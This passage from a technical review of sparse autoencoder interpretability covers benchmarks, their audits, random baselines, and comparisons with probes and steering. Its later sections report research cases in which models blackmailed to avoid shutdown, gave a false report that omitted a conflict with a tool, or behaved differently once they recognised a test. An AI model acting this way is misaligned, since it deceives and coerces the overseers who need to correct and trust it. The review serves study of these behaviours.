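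The researchers then looked at which later features each of the two features feeds. They ranked these connections by weight, adjusted for how often the connected features fire together, to put the connections that matter in real text first. The feature that changed the answer feeds others for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other mostly feeds features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

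They repeated the comparison with ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one. A score of 0 means the right feature was always ranked first, and guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 from top examples alone. Adding the favoured output tokens improved this only to 0.446, while adding the downstream connections instead improved it to 0.381. With all three, it scored 0.355.

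Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers present the work as preliminary. They also chose features that look alike, which makes the task harder than usual. Still, when given the kind of evidence that most labels are based on, Opus did little better than guessing.

Whether a feature is tied to acting on a concept or to discussing it can matter for safety. Anthropic examined features related to desperation in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one of them connected to features about acting on desperation, while the others fed into features about discussing it. That one was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when its activation was increased.

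### Scores that need no labels

All these tests need a description, generated text or an intervention. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, propose a cheaper score for vision models that uses only the SAE's own activations. They reason that if a feature is monosemantic, the images that activate it should have many other active features in common. For two such images,

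overlap = features active on both images / features active on at least one

If one image activates "wings", "beak" and "feathers" and the other activates "wings", "beak" and "water", the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. The score for "wings" is the average overlap over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

An earlier score compares the images using a separate network's embeddings, so it depends on the network chosen. The image model CLIP gives even unrelated images fairly similar embeddings, which inflates that score. Another model, DINOv3, has little of this problem. For SAEs trained on DINOv3, the two scores agreed well, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases.

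The new score measures whether a feature appears in consistent surroundings, which isn't quite the same as having one meaning. A feature for the colour red might score low because it fires on both tomatoes and fire engines, while a feature that mixes wings and beaks could score high. The score also depends on the quality of the other features in the dictionary, and it cannot identify a feature's concept or the cases the feature misses. Filus and Pokuciński found that the score tracked how much accuracy a classifier lost when they removed its most important features. However, that classifier took the SAE's features as input, so the test does not show what the vision model itself uses. They did not test the score on language models.

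### What a verified label would have to show

The feature that changed the answer about grass might be labelled "naming the colour green". Researchers would write this label from one set of passages, including some that activate the feature only weakly, and test it on another set. A judge using the label to predict where the feature activates should do clearly better than with a shuffled label, and should be able to tell this feature from the one for hex codes. Researchers would also have to report how often predictions based on the label are right in ordinary text, where the feature is rare.

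If a feature represents the colour green, new sentences that mention green in unfamiliar settings should activate it, and people should check the ones that don't. Before intervening on the feature, the researchers would write down which of the model's answers should change and which should not. For example, suppressing the feature should change the answer to a question about the colour of grass, but not the answer to an unrelated sum.

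Few labels need all of these checks. If someone only wants to search a collection of texts for mentions of green, the feature's effect on the model is irrelevant. But a claim that a model acted out of desperation depends on how the desperation feature affects the model, so a list of the feature's top examples cannot support it.

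## Scoring a whole dictionary

Checking features one at a time is too slow for comparing SAE training methods, so researchers need a score for each whole dictionary. Most now get this score from *SAEBench*, a set of eight automatic tests. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled the tests and ran them on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The SAEs had about 4,000 to 65,000 features and came from middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M.

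### What each test computes

The oldest test is the familiar curve of reconstruction against L0. Its usual measure of reconstruction is the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

Here H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when the activation is all zeros. If H is 2, H* is 2.2 and H₀ is 12, the SAE recovers 9.8 / 10, or 98%. This measure made OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary look better than it was.

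The automated interpretability test is a version of the detection method from the previous section. GPT-4o-mini describes 1,000 randomly chosen features, then uses each description to judge which of 14 passages activate the feature. Four of the passages do activate it, and the other ten are random. The score is the judge's accuracy. A judge that always answered "no" would be right about 10 times in 14, so the baseline is roughly 0.71 rather than zero or 0.5.

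Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to detect a labelled concept. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks covering professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. For each task, the method averages every feature's activation over each text and picks the k features whose averages differ most between "yes" and "no" texts. It then trains a simple classifier on those k averages and measures its accuracy on new texts. High accuracy at k = 1 means a single feature nearly captures the concept. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and tunes the classifier more carefully.

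Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier with a known bias. Suppose that every professor in its training texts is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the classifier can tell the professions apart by gender. The program finds the N features that differ most between texts about men and texts about women, sets them to zero, and tests the classifier on texts where gender and profession are unrelated:

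SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 60% to 69% and an unbiased classifier would reach 90%, the score is 9 / 30 = 0.3.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classifiers, for example one for each of four professions. The test zeroes the N features that matter most to the nurse classifier. If that classifier loses 12 percentage points of accuracy and the other three lose an average of 2, the score is 0.10. A high score means the features for one profession can be removed with little effect on the other classifiers.

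RAVEL tests edits to the model's factual knowledge. The program learns which feature activations to copy from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" so that the model answers that Paris is in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. A supervised method that learns its own directions scored 0.87.

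The absorption test returns to first letters. A linear probe supplies a direction for "starts with S". On each word, let M be the amount of this direction that the main S features contribute and A the amount that other features contribute. When the main features fall short of what is in the activation,

absorption = A / (A + M)

With M = 1 and A = 3, absorption is 0.75. Unlike the original measure, this one works in every layer and counts partial absorption. But the default settings count any other feature with a positive contribution, even if it only weakly resembles the probe, so chance overlap between directions may inflate the result.

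The last test measures unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous biological knowledge and leave other knowledge intact. Gemma 2 2B scored well enough for a meaningful test on only one existing question set.

### Better reconstruction does not reliably improve the other scores

On Gemma 2 2B, at L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and absorption, but TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed better. Gated SAEs also reconstructed better than SAEs trained with p-annealing, a variant of the L1 penalty, but had more absorption. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that the reconstruction curve does not reliably predict the other results.

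Changing the dictionary width had similar effects. Widening the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved reconstruction and interpretability scores for every design. A team that checked only those two scores would have missed that absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and that SCR fell for most of the other designs.

The best L0 also differs between tests. Interpretability was often best at a low L0, while TPP and RAVEL scores were highest above 400, far outside the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. They don't combine the tests into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M, and they suspect that a model this small represents the tested concepts poorly.

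The evidence against relying on reconstruction is fairly robust, because it holds even if only some of the other tests are sound. The case for Matryoshka SAEs depends more on which of those tests are sound.

### How large a difference has to be

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, later audited six of its tests, including sae-probes but not absorption or unlearning. Chanin first scored the same SAE, a public Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 features, five times with different seeds. Since the SAE never changed, any change in its score was noise from the test.

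| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, top 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, top 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| SCR, top 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |

The last column applies when a researcher scores two SAEs once each. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two has a standard deviation of √2 · s. With s known exactly, a 95% test would multiply this by 1.96. Chanin estimated s from only five runs, so the multiplier is 2.78:

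2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For sae-probes at k = 5, s is 0.002 and the threshold is 0.008. For TPP with 50 features, s is 0.021 and the threshold is 0.083. That threshold is nearly as large as the TPP score itself, so one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as the other for a single comparison to be meaningful.

Averaging three runs per SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3s by Chanin's formula, or 0.048 for this version of TPP. The paper gives 1.6s, which would be right only if s were known exactly. These thresholds cover only the randomness of the test, not the additional variation from training the same SAE design with another seed.

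The RAVEL score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. Each of these rates had a standard deviation of about 0.02, but their average had one of only 0.001. Evidently one rate rises when the other falls, so a gain in just one is weak evidence of a better SAE.

### Scores that fall during training

A score for quality should generally rise as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. Scores for reconstruction, probing, interpretability and RAVEL improved. With 50 or more features zeroed, TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs. At its standard setting of ten features, SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Someone using these TPP and SCR scores to decide when to stop training would have stopped far too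 early.

The four SAEs in that experiment were deliberately different. Researchers more often want to compare small changes to one design, so Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each. They differed only in how many nested prefixes the program sampled at each training step. For each of 34 scores, Chanin calculated

share due to variant = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_checkpoint)

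where the three terms are the variance between variants, between seeds of one variant, and between checkpoints of one run. In a simulation with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials.

Only seven of the 34 scores had a share above 0.20. Four were squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, and the fraction of live features. The first three of these measure nearly the same thing. The other three were sae-probes at k = 1 (0.27) and k = 5 (0.25), and RAVEL (0.25). On nine scores, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, the best variant was different for each seed.

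The other 27 scores aren't necessarily faulty. The variants may hardly differ in feature quality, in which case a good test should show no difference. Squared error ranked them in the same order with every seed, so they do differ in some way, but this experiment doesn't show which has the better features. For most of these tests, though, a paper that claims a small improvement from one run has shown very little. The tests also tended to rank the SAEs differently. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants.

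### An answer key from synthetic data

A precise test can still measure the wrong thing. Researchers can check for this with a program that generates artificial activations from known directions.

*SynthSAEBench* provides such a program, with 16,384 known directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Each artificial activation is

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄ + b

where the d's are the directions, b is a fixed offset, and the c's are strengths, nearly all of them zero. On average, 34 features are active. The most common fires on up to 40% of samples and the rarest on about 0.05%.

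Earlier artificial tests often used a handful of independent features. Here 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. Each tree has one feature at the top, and every feature above the bottom level has four children:

128 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 10,880

A child feature, such as "dog" under the parent "animal", can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child of the same parent can fire at a time. A child fires more strongly when its parent fires more strongly. The program also makes some features that aren't related in this way tend to occur together. These conditions produce absorption and hedging.

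The recommended SAE has 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number, because dictionaries for real models are probably also too narrow. *SynthSAEBench* scores recovery in three ways:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches SAE features one-to-one with true directions, as in the comparison of seeds, and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs.
- F1 compares when each SAE feature fires with when its closest true feature fires.
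- Uniqueness is the number of different true features that SAE features match most closely, divided by the number of SAE features. It falls when several SAE features crowd around one true feature.

MCC and F1 can diverge. Suppose a feature has exactly the right direction but fires on 200 samples, including all 100 that contain the concept. Its cosine similarity is 1, but its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67.

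Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 of the five designs tested, despite poor reconstruction. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so most of what the SAEs missed was detectable.

The matching pursuit SAE picks features one at a time, subtracting each feature's contribution before finding the best match to what remains. It reconstructed activations better than any other design but had poor MCC and F1. When the researchers represented the same true features in fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its recovery of the true features got worse. The other designs got worse at both. The matching pursuit SAE was apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild the activation without learning the features that produced it. Because the true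 directions are known here, this is more direct evidence against judging SAEs by reconstruction than anything in SAEBench.

The synthetic data represent every concept as a straight direction, so they include no curved features, such as a circle for the days of the week. The directions overlap only by chance, whereas a language model may place related concepts near each other. Nobody knows the right number of features or the right amount of correlation and hierarchy, and real models may have structure that no one has thought to simulate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, arguing that a design that fails when its assumptions hold has little hope on a real model. That is reasonable for ordinary SAEs, but a design built for curved features could fail here and still work well on a language model.

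### Checking the tests against the answer key

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this synthetic data, covering five designs at seven L0 levels, and built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two features is. Chanin could not include the interpretability test, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

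The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC across the 35 SAEs.

| Test | Few features used | Many features used |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 (k = 1) | +0.49 (k = 16) |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | +0.48 (k = 1) | +0.87 (k = 16) |
| TPP | −0.03 (top 10) | +0.60 (top 500) |
| SCR | +0.65 (top 10) | −0.64 (top 500) |

Sparse probing tracked recovery reasonably well, but its scores saturated. With k = 16, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

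TPP at its standard setting did not correlate with MCC. The correlation rose to +0.42 when the tasks used rare features that the SAEs were too narrow to learn, even though a good test should find nothing in that case. Chanin also included a perfect SAE, with 4,096 of the true directions and the exact activations, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

One possible reason is that both tests zero a fixed number of features. In a perfect dictionary, a single feature represents the unwanted concept, so zeroing ten also removes nine others that the classifier may need. A cruder dictionary spreads the concept over many features, so zeroing ten removes less of what the classifier needs. This could also explain why both scores fall during training when the program zeroes many features. Chanin doesn't test this explanation, but recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

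On three altered versions of the synthetic data, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, so this variation is weaker evidence than the main experiment.

The audit rules out two of the five results as evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. The RAVEL result is more reliable, since that score is steady and improves with training. The audit did not cover absorption, which the nested loss was designed to reduce. Together with the results on synthetic data, the remaining results still make a decent, though weaker, case that Matryoshka SAEs learn better features.

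### Dictionaries with random parts

Another way to check a test is to give it an SAE that cannot have learned much. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which one part stayed random:

- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to use them.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each feature responds to. The SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
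- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, an angle of about 37 degrees.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the average results over three seeds were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
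|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability and the fully trained one scored 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5. For example, one feature from the SAEs with random parts fired on expressions about future events and deadlines.

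No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' table matched the trained SAE on everything, although they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each test, so the 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for RAVEL from the soft-frozen one. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing at k = 1, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

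Where the difference was not significant, the test may have been too insensitive. The gap of 0.03 in probing at k = 1 is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin found necessary for a single comparison. On layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on RAVEL, leaving almost no difference to detect. Even so, if a dictionary with random directions scores within a few hundredths of a trained one, a high score is poor evidence that the trained one found the model's own features.

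### What a random decoder can and cannot test

Chanin ran two similar controls on a public Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 features. One kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder, so each feature wrote another feature's direction. The other had random weights throughout and thresholds set to give the same L0. Probing used k = 5, and SCR and TPP used ten features.

| Test | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random |
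|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins the SAE's description of the activation but does not change either probing score or the interpretability score. Those scores depend only on when features fire, which the encoder determines. Korznikov and colleagues got good probing and interpretability scores from SAEs with a frozen decoder, which is not very surprising because those SAEs had a fully trained encoder. The frozen encoder is the more informative baseline for these tests, and it did worse, with a probing score of 0.64 instead of 0.72 and only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

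The fully random SAE was clearly worse on most tests. The TPP result is the least certain, because the trained SAE's score varied by 0.029 between runs. The random SAE's interpretability score of 0.694 is slightly below the score of about 0.71 that always answering "no" would give.

SCR and TPP, the tests that Chanin advises against, respond to a broken decoder, while the recommended sae-probes does not. A probing score doesn't measure whether feature directions are right, so a researcher who wants to check them has to use RAVEL or another test that changes the model's activations.

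The soft-frozen decoder is harder to interpret, because 37 degrees is a lot of room in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its allowed directions coinciding with a given true direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a feature doesn't have to coincide with a true direction to be useful. Suppose its random starting direction is perpendicular to the true one. Turning 37 degrees towards it gives a cosine similarity of

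cos(90° − 37°) ≈ 0.6

which is far above chance. The soft-frozen SAE can thus learn a rough version of many true directions. When the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows only about 18 degrees, variance explained fell from 79% to 69%. RAVEL fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64. The small changes in the last two are better evidence for the researchers' argument than the original setting is.

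They chose 0.8 after noticing that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached 80% variance explained in the first 5% of training, when most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. They suspect that much of what looks like discovery is the encoder learning to use nearly random directions well, though they don't claim to have confirmed this.

### Random models

Researchers can also randomise the language model and train the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap and colleagues, 2025) as showing that SAEs find features even in models that have learned nothing. The experiment with a random GPT-2, described earlier, gave a similar result.

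A transformer with random weights still processes real text. Different tokens start with different vectors, and the random layers don't erase all the differences. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a particular word, and a judge can describe it correctly, even though the model has learned nothing about that word. The single-token features that Bricken and colleagues found after shuffling their model's weights fit this explanation.

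A good interpretability score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned, because the feature may only reflect the structure of the text. Features of trained models may still reflect learning, since a trained model may contain both the structure of the text and structure of its own. To separate the two, researchers would have to look for features that appear only after training, or check how the features affect the model's output.

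### How many true features the SAEs recovered

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test in which the true features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 features and the correct L0. A true feature counted as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. When every true feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although all three explained 67% to 73% of the variance.

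In a more realistic version, the most common features fired on about 1 sample in 16 and the rarest on about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost exclusively the most common ones.

These shares give equal weight to features that fire constantly and features that almost never fire. Based on the experiment's frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that learned only the common features would therefore explain much of the variance through features it had correctly recovered. The result is discouraging for finding rare concepts, but "7% to 9% recovered" understates how much the dictionaries capture.

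The equal-frequency result is odder, because BatchTopK differs from TopK only in sharing its budget of active features across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think that the strict limit on each sample gives TopK less freedom to settle on a wrong solution. That may be right, but the training settings could also explain such a large gap between similar designs. The directions are also unusually crowded. *SynthSAEBench* gives √(ln N / D) as a rough estimate of how much N random directions overlap in D dimensions. This is about 0.28 here and 0.11 for its own data, where it already considers the overlap comparable to that of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

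When Korznikov and colleagues tested the four designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data, TopK again came first. At k = 100, its average similarity to the true directions was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. In the benchmark's own experiments, which did not include TopK, Matryoshka did better than BatchTopK. The two teams average similarity in different ways and may have used different widths, so it isn't clear why their results disagree. Knowing the true directions evidently doesn't settle which design is best if the ranking depends on the training settings and the scoring method.

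TopK's advantage also did not carry over to Gemma, where SAEs with frozen parts stayed close to fully trained TopK SAEs on the usual tests. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They ask anyone proposing a new design to train the three baselines on the same data and report the gap on each test. This triples or quadruples the training compute, but clearly beating all three baselines at least shows that the new design's score depends on something it learned.

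## How features compare with simpler methods in use

Practical tasks test SAEs without a list of the model's underlying features. For example, labelled examples are enough to check whether a detector built from an SAE's dictionary catches harmful requests, even though nobody can check whether the dictionary contains the model's own concept of a harmful request. If the features are good, they should make such tasks easier.

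An SAE's result on a task means little without a baseline, which is a simpler method applied to the same task. A fair baseline gets the same labelled examples, the same access to the model and as much tuning as the SAE. The obvious baseline is a linear probe for detecting a concept, and a prompt that asks for the change for altering what a model writes.

An SAE can do worse than a probe on a task even if its features are correct. The probe uses labels to fit a direction for the exact concept researchers want, while the SAE's directions are fixed before the task is chosen. An SAE can also outperform a probe with incorrect features, because a feature that mixes two concepts may still be a good detector if they usually occur together. The comparison mainly shows whether an SAE is worth using for that task.

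### Detecting a known concept

If a linear probe scores an activation x by w · x, splitting x into the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and its error shows what an SAE might lose:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · (x − x̂)

A linear probe's score on a model activation is the sum of two terms, one from the SAE's reconstruction and one from the reconstruction error. Because the decoder is linear, the first term is a weighted sum of feature activations plus a constant. A linear classifier trained only on the features can reproduce that term, but it does not receive the error directly, so it will probably miss any part of the concept that lies there. But a classifier that uses only a few features has far fewer weights to fit, which should help when training data are scarce or unreliable.

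Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for this advantage on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They made the task harder in four ways: few training examples, very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts. The baselines were logistic regression and other standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

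SAE probes beat the baselines on some of the 113 datasets, but with that many datasets, almost any reasonable method would win a few by luck. The researchers therefore compared two toolkits, one with only the baselines and one that also included SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose a method from each toolkit before seeing the test results. Adding SAE probes did not consistently improve performance.

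Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple baselines on three other tasks where SAEs had first looked promising: spotting misleading cues in a dataset, finding poor-quality data and building probes that use several tokens. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called their findings "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one safety task in more depth: detecting harmful intent in user prompts. They tested their detectors on kinds of prompts that were missing from the training data. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect even on these unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the SAE further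 on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probes.

They also trained linear probes on x̂ instead of x. These probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE had discarded information that the detector needed. This loss is the second term in the equation above.

I find these two studies convincing about the SAEs they tested, but less so about SAEs in general, because public dictionaries usually have an L0 below 100 and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that probing worked best at an L0 near 200. Better training might narrow the gap. But a linear probe takes almost no compute to train once the labels exist, so an SAE would have to perform noticeably better to justify using it.

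### Steering towards a known concept

The usual test for steering is AxBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. A language model judges each steered text on whether it contains the concept (C), follows the user's instruction (I) and reads fluently (F), giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. The score is the harmonic mean:

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. A fluent paragraph about cake that ignores the user's question therefore scores 0 despite its two good ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 3 / 2.5 = 1.2.

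Wu and colleagues compared methods for steering two Gemma 2 models and for detecting concepts in their activations. On steering, prompting scored about 0.9 out of 2 on average, while SAE features scored less than 0.2. Methods that fine-tune the model or learn a steering direction from labelled examples mostly scored in between. SAE features were also worse at detecting concepts than simple supervised methods, such as subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

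Part of the problem was the choice of features, since a feature that detects a concept often does not make the model produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov dropped features with low output scores and improved SAE steering two- to threefold. That brings SAEs close to some supervised methods, but their original score was below 0.2, so even tripling it leaves them well short of prompting.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs to test whether those with higher interpretability scores are better for steering. The SAEs covered five designs and six sparsity levels on each of three models. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features with written descriptions and steered with them on ten instructions, using five to choose the steering strength and the other five to measure the steering score.

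They then compared the SAEs two at a time, 4,005 pairs in all, and counted how often the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's τ summarises this as 1 if the two rankings always agree, −1 if they always disagree and 0 if they are unrelated. It came out at 0.298. Leaving ties aside, that means agreement on

(1 + 0.298) / 2 ≈ 65%

of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The link depended a good deal on sparsity:

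| Approximate L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Only the value at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. Each column has only 15 SAEs and mixes the three language models, so differences between models may affect its value. Within a single model, τ was 0.22 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.31 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.46 for Qwen 2.5 3B. Noise in both scores lowers any correlation between them, so the true correlation may be somewhat stronger. The interpretability score seems to carry some information about steering for very sparse dictionaries.

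Wang and colleagues also tested another way to choose features, by amplifying each one and measuring how much this changed the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens. For most features the change was close to zero. Choosing features with large changes gave steering scores 52.52% higher on average than choosing them by output score. With these features, the correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its steering score (τ) fell to about zero. An SAE's interpretability score is an average over many features, most of which barely affect the next token, so it depends little on the few that steer best.

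### Applications by model developers

*Qwen-Scope*, by the Qwen Team, reports the most varied set of applications. In one case, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the features by how strongly they fired on the answer, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. In another case, the team changed the style of a story by amplifying a feature for classical Chinese. Both are single examples with no baseline. An obvious baseline would be to tell the model which language or style to use.

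For toxicity classification, the team selects features that fire on toxic text and applies a simple rule to them. It also tests whether features found with English examples work in other languages. If they do, developers need less labelled data for those languages. But a linear probe trained on English may also transfer, so a fair test would train the probe on the same examples.

Two other applications change how the model learns. The first reduces code-switching (unwanted changes of language) by adding a penalty to fine-tuning that discourages the model from activating features for the wrong language. The second reduces endless repetition by amplifying repetition features during reinforcement learning, so that the model produces repetitive answers that serve as bad examples. Repetition is rare in ordinary training runs, so the model would otherwise have few chances to learn to avoid it.

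I think the repetition method is the more interesting of the two, because it uses features to create data that are hard to collect. An improvement over ordinary training would show that the method works, but not that it needs an SAE. Ordinary software can detect repeated phrases or Chinese characters, so a penalty on the text itself would be a strong baseline. One could also create the bad examples by prompting the model to repeat itself.

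The Qwen Team also uses features to compare benchmarks without running many models on them. It records which features are active on the last token of each question and uses the combined list to represent the benchmark. It discusses two similar questions, one about what percentage of someone's thread spools are blue and the other about what percentage of someone's socks are red. If a benchmark has many such pairs, adding more questions soon stops adding new features to the list. Ordinary text embeddings might reveal the same overlap, so they would be the baseline for judging this method.

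### Features in investigations

When researchers don't know why a model did something, a list of active features can suggest an explanation. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied versions of GPT-4o that misbehaved on unrelated questions after being trained on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure computer code. They looked for SAE features that had become more active after this training and found one that fired on quotations from morally questionable characters, which they called a "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Before this result, few people would have thought to build a dataset of such quotations to explain the effects of training on bad code.

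In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered only 48.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly under what the researchers call harm pressure. Suppressing a single refusal feature from a crosscoder raised its accuracy to 93%, which is good evidence that the tendency to refuse was causing the errors.

Features also helped to explain a false report by Claude Opus 4.6 during Anthropic's checks before release (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Anyone reading the transcript could see the mismatch, but not where 491 came from. The researchers traced which features influenced the answer and found that an "ends in 91"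 feature, active before the tool replied, had more influence than an "ends in 92" feature that was active on the tool's output. So the model had worked out the sum itself and relied on its own result.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind, 2025) notes that, in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAEs did no better than ordinary steering at suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic's usual tests had found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model recognised them as tests. When the auditors subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation" from its activations, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. By then the auditors knew which concept they wanted and could get a direction for it by contrasting suitable examples.

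### The case for discovery

Nanda and colleagues conclude that SAEs are good for finding unexpected things, but that someone who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it. Their examples include features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or place, signs that a model is planning ahead, and evidence of a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* also argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to studying known ones.

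An SAE needs no labels and produces thousands of candidate concepts, so it might find one that nobody has thought of. A probe can't do this because it needs examples of the concept. I think this argument for SAEs is right but limited. An SAE can miss rare concepts, and there are other discovery methods to compare it with, such as reading the model's answers or searching its training data.

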